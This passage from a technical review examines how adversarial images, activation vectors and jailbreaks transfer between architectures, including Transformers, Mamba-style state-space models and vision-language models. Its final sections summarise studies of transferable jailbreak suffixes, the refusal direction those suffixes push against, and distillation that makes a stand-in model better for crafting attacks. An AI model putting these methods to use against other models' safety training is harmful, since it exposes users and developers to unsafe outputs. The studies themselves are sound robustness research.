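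The combined models did much worse on Wikipedia text. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 11.3 for RWKV and 16.2 for Pythia, but 45.0 for the combination with five Pythia layers first. The adapter was trained on only 2,075 short sequences of instruction data. A linear map (with a constant term) fitted to Wikipedia text reduced the perplexity to 21.7, so the narrow training data probably explains much of the increase.

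Linear maps also predicted 49% of the variance in one model's vectors from the other's on new text, and 54% the other way. Yet CKA between layers at the same depth averaged only 0.05. A low CKA therefore doesn't rule out a useful map between two models, perhaps because CKA depends heavily on a few dominant directions.

The same experiment with two models of one architecture is missing, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from joining a Transformer to a recurrent network and how much comes from joining any two separately trained models. Kotama and colleagues cite one case of loss within a single architecture. Zhang and Xin mapped activations between small Pythia models and explained 88% of the variance, but performance on multi-step reasoning still fell when they put the mapped activations into the receiving model.

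### Recognising an activation and acting on it

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between predicting a model's activations and influencing its behaviour. For each of three pairs of models drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, the study trained a small network to map one model's vector for a question to the other's. On 20 new questions, the mapped vector was closest to the correct one 45% to 50% of the time, against 5% by chance. The uncertainty is large with so few questions (25% to 65% for a score of 45%), but the scores are clearly above chance.

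Cárdenas Piepereit then put the mapped vector into the second model at the end of a prompt that contained only "Answer:", and let the model write 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the resulting text was closer to the original question than to the other 19. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, 23.3% of trials succeeded, compared with none when the vector came from a different question. No trials succeeded for either pair with Mistral as the receiving model. Even the successful texts were only loosely related to the original questions. For example, a vector for a question about the square of 9 led to text about the area of a triangle.

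The positive result rests on 7 successes in 30 trials, made up of three attempts at each of ten questions. The significance test treats the trials as independent, so its corrected p-value of 0.047 probably overstates the evidence. The title's "architecture-dependent" is also misleading for this question, because all the models were Transformers and the three in this test process text in the same direction. Differences in size, instruction training or numerical precision could explain why Mistral did not respond.

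Zeng and colleagues' transplants between hybrids succeeded far more often, but their vector only had to indicate which entry to look up in a dictionary already in the receiving model's prompt. Cárdenas Piepereit's vector had to carry a whole question to a model that had almost no other input. Kotama and colleagues translated the vector at every token, so the receiving model could draw on the whole prompt. How well activations carry over may therefore depend as much on how much information a single vector has to carry as on the two architectures.

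## Why adversarial images transfer between models, and how far across architectures

An adversarial image made for one classifier can be given directly to another, whereas activations usually need a fitted map to pass between models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that many adversarial examples for one image classifier also fooled other networks, including some with different numbers of layers and some trained on a separate set of images. This was surprising because a flaw in one network's weights should not normally appear in another.

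Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. A linear score adds up a contribution from every pixel, so thousands of changes that are too small to see can together change the score a lot. To exploit this, they introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$:

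$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is the network's error on the image $x$, and the sign of the gradient determines whether the attacker raises or lowers each value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a later attack, takes several smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within the limit. A limit of 8/255 means that no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

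Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that adversarial images transfer because networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so changing an image in a direction that causes errors in one network also causes errors in the others.

### Aligned gradients

Define a classifier's error score as its highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the right class. The classifier makes a mistake when this number is positive. Let $g_S$ be the gradient of the error score in the source model and $g_T$ the gradient in the target. The attacker changes the image by a vector $\delta$ of length $e$ along the source gradient. If the target is roughly linear over that distance, its error score changes by

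$$g_T^\top \delta = g_T^\top \frac{e\, g_S}{\|g_S\|} = e\,\|g_T\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose the target's error score is −2 and its gradient has length 4. An attacker with access to the target can follow its gradient and reach the decision boundary, where the score is 0, with a change of length 0.5. If the attacker has only the source's gradient, and its cosine with the target's is 0.5, reaching the boundary takes a change of length 1. If the cosine is 0.05, it takes a change of length 10. When changes are limited to length 1, the attack just reaches the boundary at a cosine of 0.5, but at 0.05 it only raises the score to −1.8.

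A cosine of 0.05 is still far above chance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.0026. Two networks can therefore have clearly related gradients even though attacks almost never transfer between them, so a low transfer rate is weak evidence that they have nothing in common.

For FGSM, which moves every value by the same amount, a simpler measure can replace the cosine. Let $p$ be the share of values at which the two gradients have the same sign, with each value weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. The transferred attack has $2p-1$ times the effect of a direct one, so it has half the effect when $p$ is 75% and a twentieth when $p$ is only 52.5%.

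The cosine is also the same whichever model is the source, so it can't explain the difference when attacks transfer better from A to B than from B to A. B may have a longer gradient or smaller margins, or the attack may depend on curvature, which the linear formula ignores. Curvature matters less in smooth models, whose gradients change slowly. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) lists smoothness and gradient similarity among the factors that earlier studies linked to transfer.

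*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the image regions where pairs of classifiers are sensitive to attack. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between classifiers trained to resist attacks, even those with different architectures. Transfer rates followed the same pattern. Among the resistant classifiers, plain PGD did about as well as an attack designed to transfer, so the similarity between the models seems to have mattered more than how sophisticated the attack was.

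Alignment explains how an attack transfers, but not why the gradients of separately trained networks should be aligned at all.

### Shared adversarial directions

Adversarial images may transfer partly because each network has many adversarial directions, which makes two networks more likely to share some. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated how many there are. If directions are at right angles to each other, their squared cosines with the gradient add up to at most 1, so $k$ directions with equal cosines can each have a cosine of at most $1/\sqrt{k}$. For example, 25 directions could each have a cosine of 0.2. Each raises the error score a fifth as fast as the gradient does, which is enough to fool the network if the attacker may change the image five times as much as the shortest attack requires.

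On images of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found about 25 independent directions that fooled both the source network and a second network. They also altered the digits by adding a cue that a quadratic model could use but a linear one could not, and attacks on the linear model did not transfer to the quadratic one. This gives the architecture view limited support, because two models can learn from the same data and still rely on different cues if one of them can't express the better cue. This may not apply to modern classifiers, which are all flexible enough to use very complicated cues.

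### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the best-known explanation that attributes transfer to the data. They argue that images contain patterns that really predict the class but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but using them makes a classifier more accurate. If several networks learn the same fragile patterns, an attack that reverses them will fool all of those networks.

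To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a class at random, changed the picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

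The new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained one and 10% for guessing. The labels looked wrong to people, so the classifier must have learned mainly from the small changes.

A stricter version gave every class the label of the next class in the list. A classifier that relied on the visible content would learn to call every dog by the next class's name and get almost everything wrong. The accuracy of 43.7% is therefore better evidence, even though it was lower than with random labels. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels, 64.4% with shifted labels and 96.6% with normal training.

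Ilyas and colleagues also compared five architectures. Those that learned more from the relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50 were more vulnerable to attacks made with a ResNet-50. This fits their explanation well, but they tested only five architectures, all convolutional. A good test for state-space models would be to train one on pictures made with a Transformer and relabelled in the same way. If it learned as much from them as a second Transformer did, the two designs would have to share many fragile features.

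The explanation does not cover every adversarial example. In a reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that fooled one network but not others. A classifier trained on these images with the wrong labels learned almost nothing about the real classes. Some attacks therefore exploit quirks of a single network, which is compatible with the view that attacks transfer when they exploit patterns in the data.

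Shared fragile features also don't imply similar internal representations. Two networks can produce the same output for every input even if the hidden vectors of one are a rotated version of the other's. Every adversarial image then transfers between them, but a change to the first network's hidden vector may do almost nothing when applied to the second's. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) makes this argument and reports that in image classifiers, noise added to the image transferred but noise added to the representation did not. The transfer of adversarial images is therefore evidence that two networks react to the same changes in the input, but only weak evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis.

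### Convolutional networks and vision Transformers

A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) found that adversarial examples did not readily transfer between vision Transformers and convolutional networks.

Other experiments also found that attacks transfer better within each group, convolutional networks or Transformers, than between them. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), a standard attack built on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, succeeded 37% to 47% of the time on three other convolutional networks, but only 12% to 26% of the time on four Transformer-type models. In *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021), attacks built on DeiT-S, a Transformer with the same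 layout as ViT, fooled four other Transformers 61% to 93% of the time and three convolutional networks 46% to 56% of the time. The two papers' rates are not directly comparable because they used different models.

Transfer rates between models of the same architecture type also differ by type. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91% to 93% between ViTs and 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. A 50% transfer rate across architectures would therefore be a larger drop from the ViT baseline than from the convolutional one.

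Much of the difficulty of transferring adversarial images between architectures also depends on the attack. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), a basic attack built on ResNet-50 fooled four vision Transformers 4% to 6% of the time, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Replacing the single source network with a Bayesian version, roughly an average over many plausible sets of weights, raised this to between 22% and 44%. The targets were the same, so the basic attack's low rates mostly reflected its dependence on details of one ResNet-50.

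Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) found in *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* that attacks generated using Transformers transfer to other models better than other models' attacks transfer to Transformers. They gave each model two normalised scores, one for how well its attacks fool other models and one for how often other models' attacks fool it. On a dataset of small images in 100 classes, ViT scored 0.88 as a source and 0.30 as a target, while two ResNets averaged 0.59 as sources and 0.96 as targets.

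They conclude that the Transformer architecture is responsible. This is too strong, because they tested only one pure ViT, which had more parameters than either ResNet, and the pattern was much weaker on another of their three datasets. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ViTs of several sizes. The largest ViT kept 89.1% accuracy after an attack from ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 kept 81.9% after an attack from that ViT. The smallest ViT kept only 75.9% after an attack from ResNet-50, while ResNet-50 kept 82.7% after an attack from the smallest ViT. The advantage therefore seems to depend on the particular model as well as on the architecture.

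### Separating architecture from training

Two models with different architectures usually also differ in how they were trained. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied these factors separately. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for each combination of six network designs (three convolutional and three Transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets with different kinds of manipulation. They tested attacks at 8/255 on all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

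One attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The other, CW-EOT, looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when source and target shared a property, with the other relevant properties held fixed:

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
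| Broad family (convolutional or Transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

Adversarial images transferred about as well between a convolutional model and a Transformer as between two models of the same type. Sharing the exact design mattered much more, but some of that effect may come from shared weights, since detectors with the same design and pretraining probably started from the same pretrained network.

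The relative importance of data and architecture also depended on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack exploits local details of a particular network, while CW-EOT exploits cues that different networks learn from the same data. This is plausible because a change that works at only one position would fail under the random shifts. However, they did not measure gradients or representations, and they trained each detector only once.

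Average success rates can also understate how vulnerable a model is. Attacks from a single source model fooled a target 7.2% of the time on average with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as vulnerable if any attack from any permitted source succeeded on it. Even after they excluded sources that shared the target's design or all of its manipulated training images, 64.5% of images were vulnerable. This is an upper bound, because a real attacker would have to try the attacks on the target to find one that works. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several sources, similarly criticises earlier evaluations for ignoring how much the choice of sources affects the results.

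### Vision state-space models

VMamba and Vim adapt Mamba to images. Both cut the image into patches and read them with state-space layers, VMamba along four scanning paths and Vim forwards and backwards. VMamba is hierarchical, meaning it processes the image at increasingly coarse resolution, as does Swin, a Transformer that limits attention to local windows. Vim keeps one resolution throughout, as ViT and DeiT do.

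Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, tested transfer between these models and Transformers in both directions, using PGD with a very small limit of 1/255. The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy each target lost, calculated from their results (Ti and T stand for tiny, S for small):

| Pair | Loss of the Transformer, attacked from the state-space model | Loss of the state-space model, attacked from the Transformer |
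|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T and Swin-T | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| VMamba-S and Swin-S | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| VMamba-T and DeiT-Ti | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| VMamba-S and ViT-S | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Vim-Ti and DeiT-Ti | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| Vim-S and ViT-S | 16.4 | 5.7 |
| Vim-Ti and Swin-T | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Vim-S and Swin-S | 3.9 | 2.3 |

Attacks transferred best between models with the same layout, even though one model used attention and the other a recurrent state. The Transformer that behaved most like VMamba was Swin, and those that behaved most like Vim were DeiT and ViT. One exception was a base-size VMamba whose attacks lowered Swin's accuracy by only 3.5 points, while attacks from another version of the same size lowered it by 14.7.

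Training may be part of the reason, along with layout. VMamba largely follows Swin's training procedure, and Vim follows DeiT's, so the models that match in layout also match in training.

In most of the same-layout pairs, transferred attacks hurt the Transformer more than the state-space model. The cosine is the same in both directions, so the Transformers are probably more sensitive. Under a direct attack of the same size, Swin-T lost 73.9 points and VMamba-T lost 53.9. Relative to those losses, the transferred attacks did almost the same damage to both models, 17% for Swin-T and 15% for VMamba-T. For the small versions, the figures were 21% and 15%, so sensitivity explains only part of the difference there.

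Du and colleagues did not test attacks between two Transformers with different layouts, so their results alone can't show whether a loss of 3 points is unusually small. Malik and colleagues tested many more pairs, with one-step FGSM attacks at 8/255. This table gives the target's accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means better transfer:

| Source | VMamba-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-T |
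|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | direct attack | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.5 |
| Swin-T | 72.4 | direct attack | 71.5 | 76.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 69.0 | 67.1 | direct attack | 76.9 |
| ViT-T | 85.9 | 75.7 | 85.1 | direct attack |
| MambaVision-T | 77.7 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 78.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 75.9 |

The targets start from different accuracies, so only numbers in the same column can be compared fairly. Of these sources, ConvNeXt-T produced the attacks that lowered VMamba-T's accuracy the most. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network whose developers borrowed many design and training choices from Swin. Attacks therefore transfer fairly well among VMamba, Swin and ConvNeXt, although these models use recurrence, attention and convolution respectively. Attacks made on ViT-T transferred less well to Swin-T than those made on VMamba-T, even though ViT-T and Swin-T both use attention.

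Sharing Mamba layers was not enough for good transfer. Adversarial images made on MambaVision, a hybrid of Mamba and attention, did less damage to VMamba-T than those made on Swin-T or ConvNeXt-T. A hierarchical layout was not enough either. ResNet-50 also processes images at increasingly coarse resolution, but its adversarial images transferred poorly to all three models in the group. Either the finer details of the design or the training procedure must matter too.

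The specific design still had some effect. Attacks from VMamba-S reduced VMamba-T's accuracy to 62.2%, about 7 points lower than attacks from ConvNeXt-T did. This agrees with Mamede and colleagues, who found that the exact design mattered more than the broad family. FGSM is a weak attack that left VMamba-T with 42.9% accuracy even when the attacker had full access to the model, but Malik and colleagues report similar transfer patterns for PGD.

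These results count against the idea that a recurrent state protects an image classifier from attacks built on Transformers. All of these models can classify ImageNet, yet attacks transfer much better between some pairs than others, so the shared task and images are not enough to explain transfer. Whether a model uses attention or recurrence doesn't explain the differences either.

### Larger edits and recent benchmarks

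Recent benchmarks mostly leave out state-space models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a large review, for example, tests attacks on four convolutional networks, four vision Transformers and five defences. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) is an exception. It includes Vim as a source and target and MambaVision as a target, but it studies visible, natural-looking edits rather than tiny pixel changes.

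One of the attacks they tested, DiffAttack, alters a picture with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. These are its success rates from two sources:

| Target | From Swin (%) | From Vim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 58.1 | 62.7 |
| DeiT | 63.9 | 63.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 67.2 | 49.7 |
| MambaVision | 65.5 | 52.7 |

Vim was as good a source as Swin for attacks on ViT and DeiT, which share Vim's layout, but a much worse one for attacks on ConvNeXt and MambaVision. Du and colleagues found the same pattern with a very different kind of attack.

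Song and colleagues also developed an attack in which a language model proposes edits to a picture, such as a new background or different weather, and keeps those that mislead a classifier. They then reused the written instructions on new pictures of the same class. On average across 11 classifiers, instructions found with Swin led to errors on 43% of pictures, and those found with Vim led to errors on 42%.

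This is weaker evidence of a shared vulnerability than it seems. The count includes pictures that a classifier would have got wrong without any edit. Instructions from a simpler version of the method, without the guided search, led to errors on 31% and 27% of pictures. The instructions found with Swin also caused fewer errors on Swin itself (37%) than on ResNet-50 (49%). These instructions probably make pictures harder to classify in general, rather than exploiting a weakness that Swin shares with the other models.

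### Targeted attacks

All of these results are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier makes any mistake. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, so it fails if the attacker wants a picture of a dog classified as a teapot and the target model answers "cat". With a thousand classes, 999 answers count as success for an untargeted attack, but only one does for a targeted attack. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes the difficulty of targeted attacks to the need to steer the picture precisely towards one class's boundary.

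In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured how often targeted adversarial images made on ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, transferred to other models. With a strong attack, 77.9% of the images produced the chosen class in DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, but only 3.9% did in ViT, a Transformer, and 0.4% in CLIP, a Transformer-based model trained on captioned images. The researchers take this as a sign that ordinary convolutional networks and Transformers learn largely different features.

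Their main result complicates this conclusion because it shows that architecture is not an absolute barrier to transfer. They repeated the attack with a "slightly robust" ResNet-50, which had been trained to withstand very small adversarial changes. The targeted transfer rate rose to 84.0% on DenseNet-121, 33.4% on ViT and 11.2% on CLIP. The source model had the same convolutional architecture as before, so the change in training alone made targeted transfer to ViT more than eight times as frequent.

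The explanation based on fragile features could still account for this result, although a more robust source should use fewer of them. The most fragile features may often be specific to one network, while moderately fragile ones are more widely shared. Training against very small changes would then remove the first kind and leave the second. Too much robustness made the attacks on ordinary convolutional networks less successful again, which is consistent with this explanation. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the fragile features that ordinary networks rely on.

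A successful targeted attack is also better evidence that two networks share features than an untargeted one, because both networks must connect the same change to an image with the same class. The comparisons by Du, Malik, Song and their colleagues only counted mistakes, so they don't show whether VMamba and Swin make the same ones. Targeted attacks from a slightly robust ResNet-50 could test this. Similar success rates on VMamba, Swin and ConvNeXt would mean the three models probably recognise the chosen classes by similar features. A much lower rate on VMamba would mean the untargeted results overstate its similarity to the other two.

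## Whether attacks on language models transfer between models

Text consists of whole tokens, so an attack on a language model has to add or replace tokens, whereas an attack on an image can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Some jailbreaks end in a suffix, a string of apparent nonsense found by a computer search. Others use ordinary language, for example by asking the model to play a character. Both kinds sometimes transfer between models, but almost all the evidence comes from Transformers.

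### The first transferable suffixes

Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made the best-known early claim that one suffix can work on many models. They searched for suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models. They then attached the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded:

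| Target | Request alone | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The last column counts a request as a success if at least one suffix worked, so it measures the risk from an attacker with several attempts, not the reliability of one suffix. The suffixes also worked on models that split text into different tokens, so transfer does not require a shared tokenizer.

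Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, found that adversarial triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. The first version of the paper, from 2024, was titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Models trained by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak and more robust than models trained only to imitate good answers.

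Both results can be right because they involve different targets. Vicuna was also trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it was a rough copy of one of the models that Zou and colleagues attacked. A comparison of Transformer and Mamba architectures therefore needs models with the same safety training. Otherwise, a difference in transfer may have nothing to do with attention or recurrence.

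### How transfer depends on the attack

*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreaks, measured how well 13 attacks transferred from four source models to Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2. The average success rate on the targets ranged from 3.7% for an attack that hides the request in a cipher to 43.4% for one that adapts its prompts to the source model. An attack based on persuasion reached 35.8%.

The review also reports a transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source. The persuasion attack had an average ratio of 0.90, so it worked almost as well on the targets as on the source. The adaptive attack had a ratio of only 0.46, although it succeeded more often. A high ratio can be misleading when an attack is weak on its source. One attack had a ratio of 2.62 but succeeded on only 11.4% of attempts against the targets.

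Ratios above 1 probably arise when the source has better safety training than the target. A prompt that often fails against a well-defended model may easily get past a weaker one. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports the same asymmetry. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama 3.2. Transfer between a Transformer and a Mamba model would therefore need testing in both directions.

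According to *SoK*, these shared weaknesses persist "across architectures", but all three targets are Transformers, so the evidence is about model families from different developers.

### What a successful suffix does inside a model

Ball and colleagues looked for the internal changes that accompany transfer. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four Transformers, or 10,000 suffixes per model. For each model they computed a refusal direction $v$, the average residual-stream vector for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. They then measured how far a suffix pushes a request away from refusal:

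$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + suffix}}, v\rangle$$

Here $a$ is the residual-stream vector at the end of the instruction. If the inner product falls from 8 to 3, the push is 5.

The suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed a model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Shifts at right angles to that direction mattered less, and their effect varied between models. Requests that were only weakly aligned with the refusal direction before a suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix for one also worked on the other.

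Much of this analysis concerns transfer between requests within one model, so it is less informative about transfer between models, but it suggests why a meaningless string could work on two models. Each model needs some internal distinction between requests to refuse and requests to answer, and the string has to move the request across that boundary in both.

The same measurement is possible in Mamba because it requires only a residual stream, but it may not be very informative in the models that researchers have compared so far. When Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba-2.8B and a Transformer with matching training, the refusal vectors had little or no effect on either model.

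### Similar models share more jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict which jailbreaks transfer between models. Their paper, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (later retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), used 20 open models, all Transformers, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters.

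They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength on the source model is its average score over the ten answers. It succeeds on the target model if at least one of the target's ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

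To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues used a form of mKNN on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 100 neighbours per prompt. They divided the number of shared neighbours by the number that appeared in either model's list. If two models share a fraction $s$ of their neighbours, this score is

$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

so it is lower than ordinary mKNN unless the models agree completely or not at all.

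For each pair of models, they measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails, so chance gives 0.5. They report 380 pairs, which counts each pair once in each direction, but they averaged the results for the two directions, so there are 190 distinct pairs.

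No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure, while some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, which leaves 15 pairs. Three of the six are closely related Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

AUROC measures whether the same prompts do relatively well on both models, not how many succeed. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts succeed on the target, and these were the ten strongest on the source, the AUROC is still 1. Some jailbreaks may also work better than others on every model, which would explain the high scores between dissimilar models. Similar models often come from the same developer, so they may share safety training as well as representations.

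### Raising similarity on purpose

To test whether the correlation was causal, Angell and colleagues made three source models more similar to their targets by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B on outputs from Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-14B on outputs from Gemma-2-27B. The training data contained the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and 5,120 of the source's own refusals, which were included to preserve its safety training. It contained none of the target's answers to harmful requests.

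Similarity between the Gemma and Qwen models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula above, they went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity in the other two pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the source model then succeeded more often on the target model, both for the fixed set of prompts and for new attacks that the researchers built on the distilled models.

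This is good evidence that an attacker can improve a stand-in for a target without sending the target a harmful request. It is weaker evidence that similar representations cause transfer, because distillation directly trains the source to behave like the target, and the similar representations could be a side effect. Transfer also did not follow the same curve as similarity, which rose early in training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer. Distilling from a third model would be a useful control, because it would show whether any extra training on harmless answers has a similar effect.

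Results on fine-tuned copies of a single model are mixed. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained probes on the representations of Llama-2-7B-chat to predict which jailbreaks would transfer to models fine-tuned from it. The probes' predictions were correct roughly 75% of the time or more, even for a fine-tuned model that was not used to train them. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes that worked on a base model never worked on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Since *Snare* proposes a defence against suffixes, its form of adaptation may be unusually good at blocking them. Even so, a shared architecture and starting weights do not guarantee transfer.

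### A shared input and separate internal spaces

Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, are a puzzling exception to the general pattern of transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 of them. Pictures optimised to jailbreak one model had little or no effect on others, even those with the same vision network or language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between nearly identical models, such as two checkpoints from one training run.

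*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, explains these failures with the same argument as for image classifiers, that changes to internal vectors transfer only if the vectors are aligned. Suppose a network turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ and computes its output as $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network uses the vector $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Its output is the same for every input:

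$$(Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

Any change to the input therefore affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. The most effective $\delta$ of a given length points along $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the ratio of the second effect to the first is

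$$\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$.

For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, this cosine averages zero and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{H}$. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. An internal change that raises the first network's score by 10 would typically change the second's by about 0.16, and half the time it would lower it. The chance that the second effect is at least a tenth as large as the first is less than three in a billion. Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect as falling exponentially with $H$, but by their formula the size falls only as $1/\sqrt{H}$, while the chance of a large effect falls exponentially.

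### Tests with soft prompts and pictures

To test this on language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are sequences of 80 vectors that go directly into the model and need not correspond to any words. These prompts jailbroke the model they were optimised on, though not reliably, and were mostly ineffective on other models with vectors of the same length. They transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama 3 model (the original and fine-tuned checkpoints).

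The similarity scores help explain the difference. When two of the 13 versions processed the same text, their vectors had an average cosine above 0.9. For independently developed models, it was below 0.05. CKA was above 0.99 for the related versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA and mKNN both ignore rotation, so a high score on either, as in Angell and colleagues' study, doesn't mean a vector from one model will work unchanged in another.

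Text attacks on vision-language models transferred. Gupta and colleagues optimised suffixes on two models at a time and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed higher on models with the same underlying language model. The vision part made little or no difference to success.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, attributes the contrast to how inputs enter a model. Text goes through a discrete tokenizer that models share, whereas a picture goes through a projector, which is trained separately for each model and turns the vision network's output into vectors for the language model. On this account, a picture acts like an attack on internal vectors. Gupta and colleagues support this with the finding that attacks transferred when the
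 projector's output was optimised directly, for the language model alone.

The comparison with internal attacks is imperfect, because every vision-language model receives the same pixels. Image classifiers also convert pixels into their own vectors, yet attacks on them transfer. The proof implies that attacks would transfer perfectly between two vision-language models that computed the same function of the pixels, even if their projectors were very different. The failures to transfer therefore imply that the models respond differently to adversarial pictures, perhaps because training a projector on ordinary pictures does little to determine its response to strange ones. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that they did not study models that process pictures and text together from the start.

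### What this predicts for a Transformer and a Mamba model

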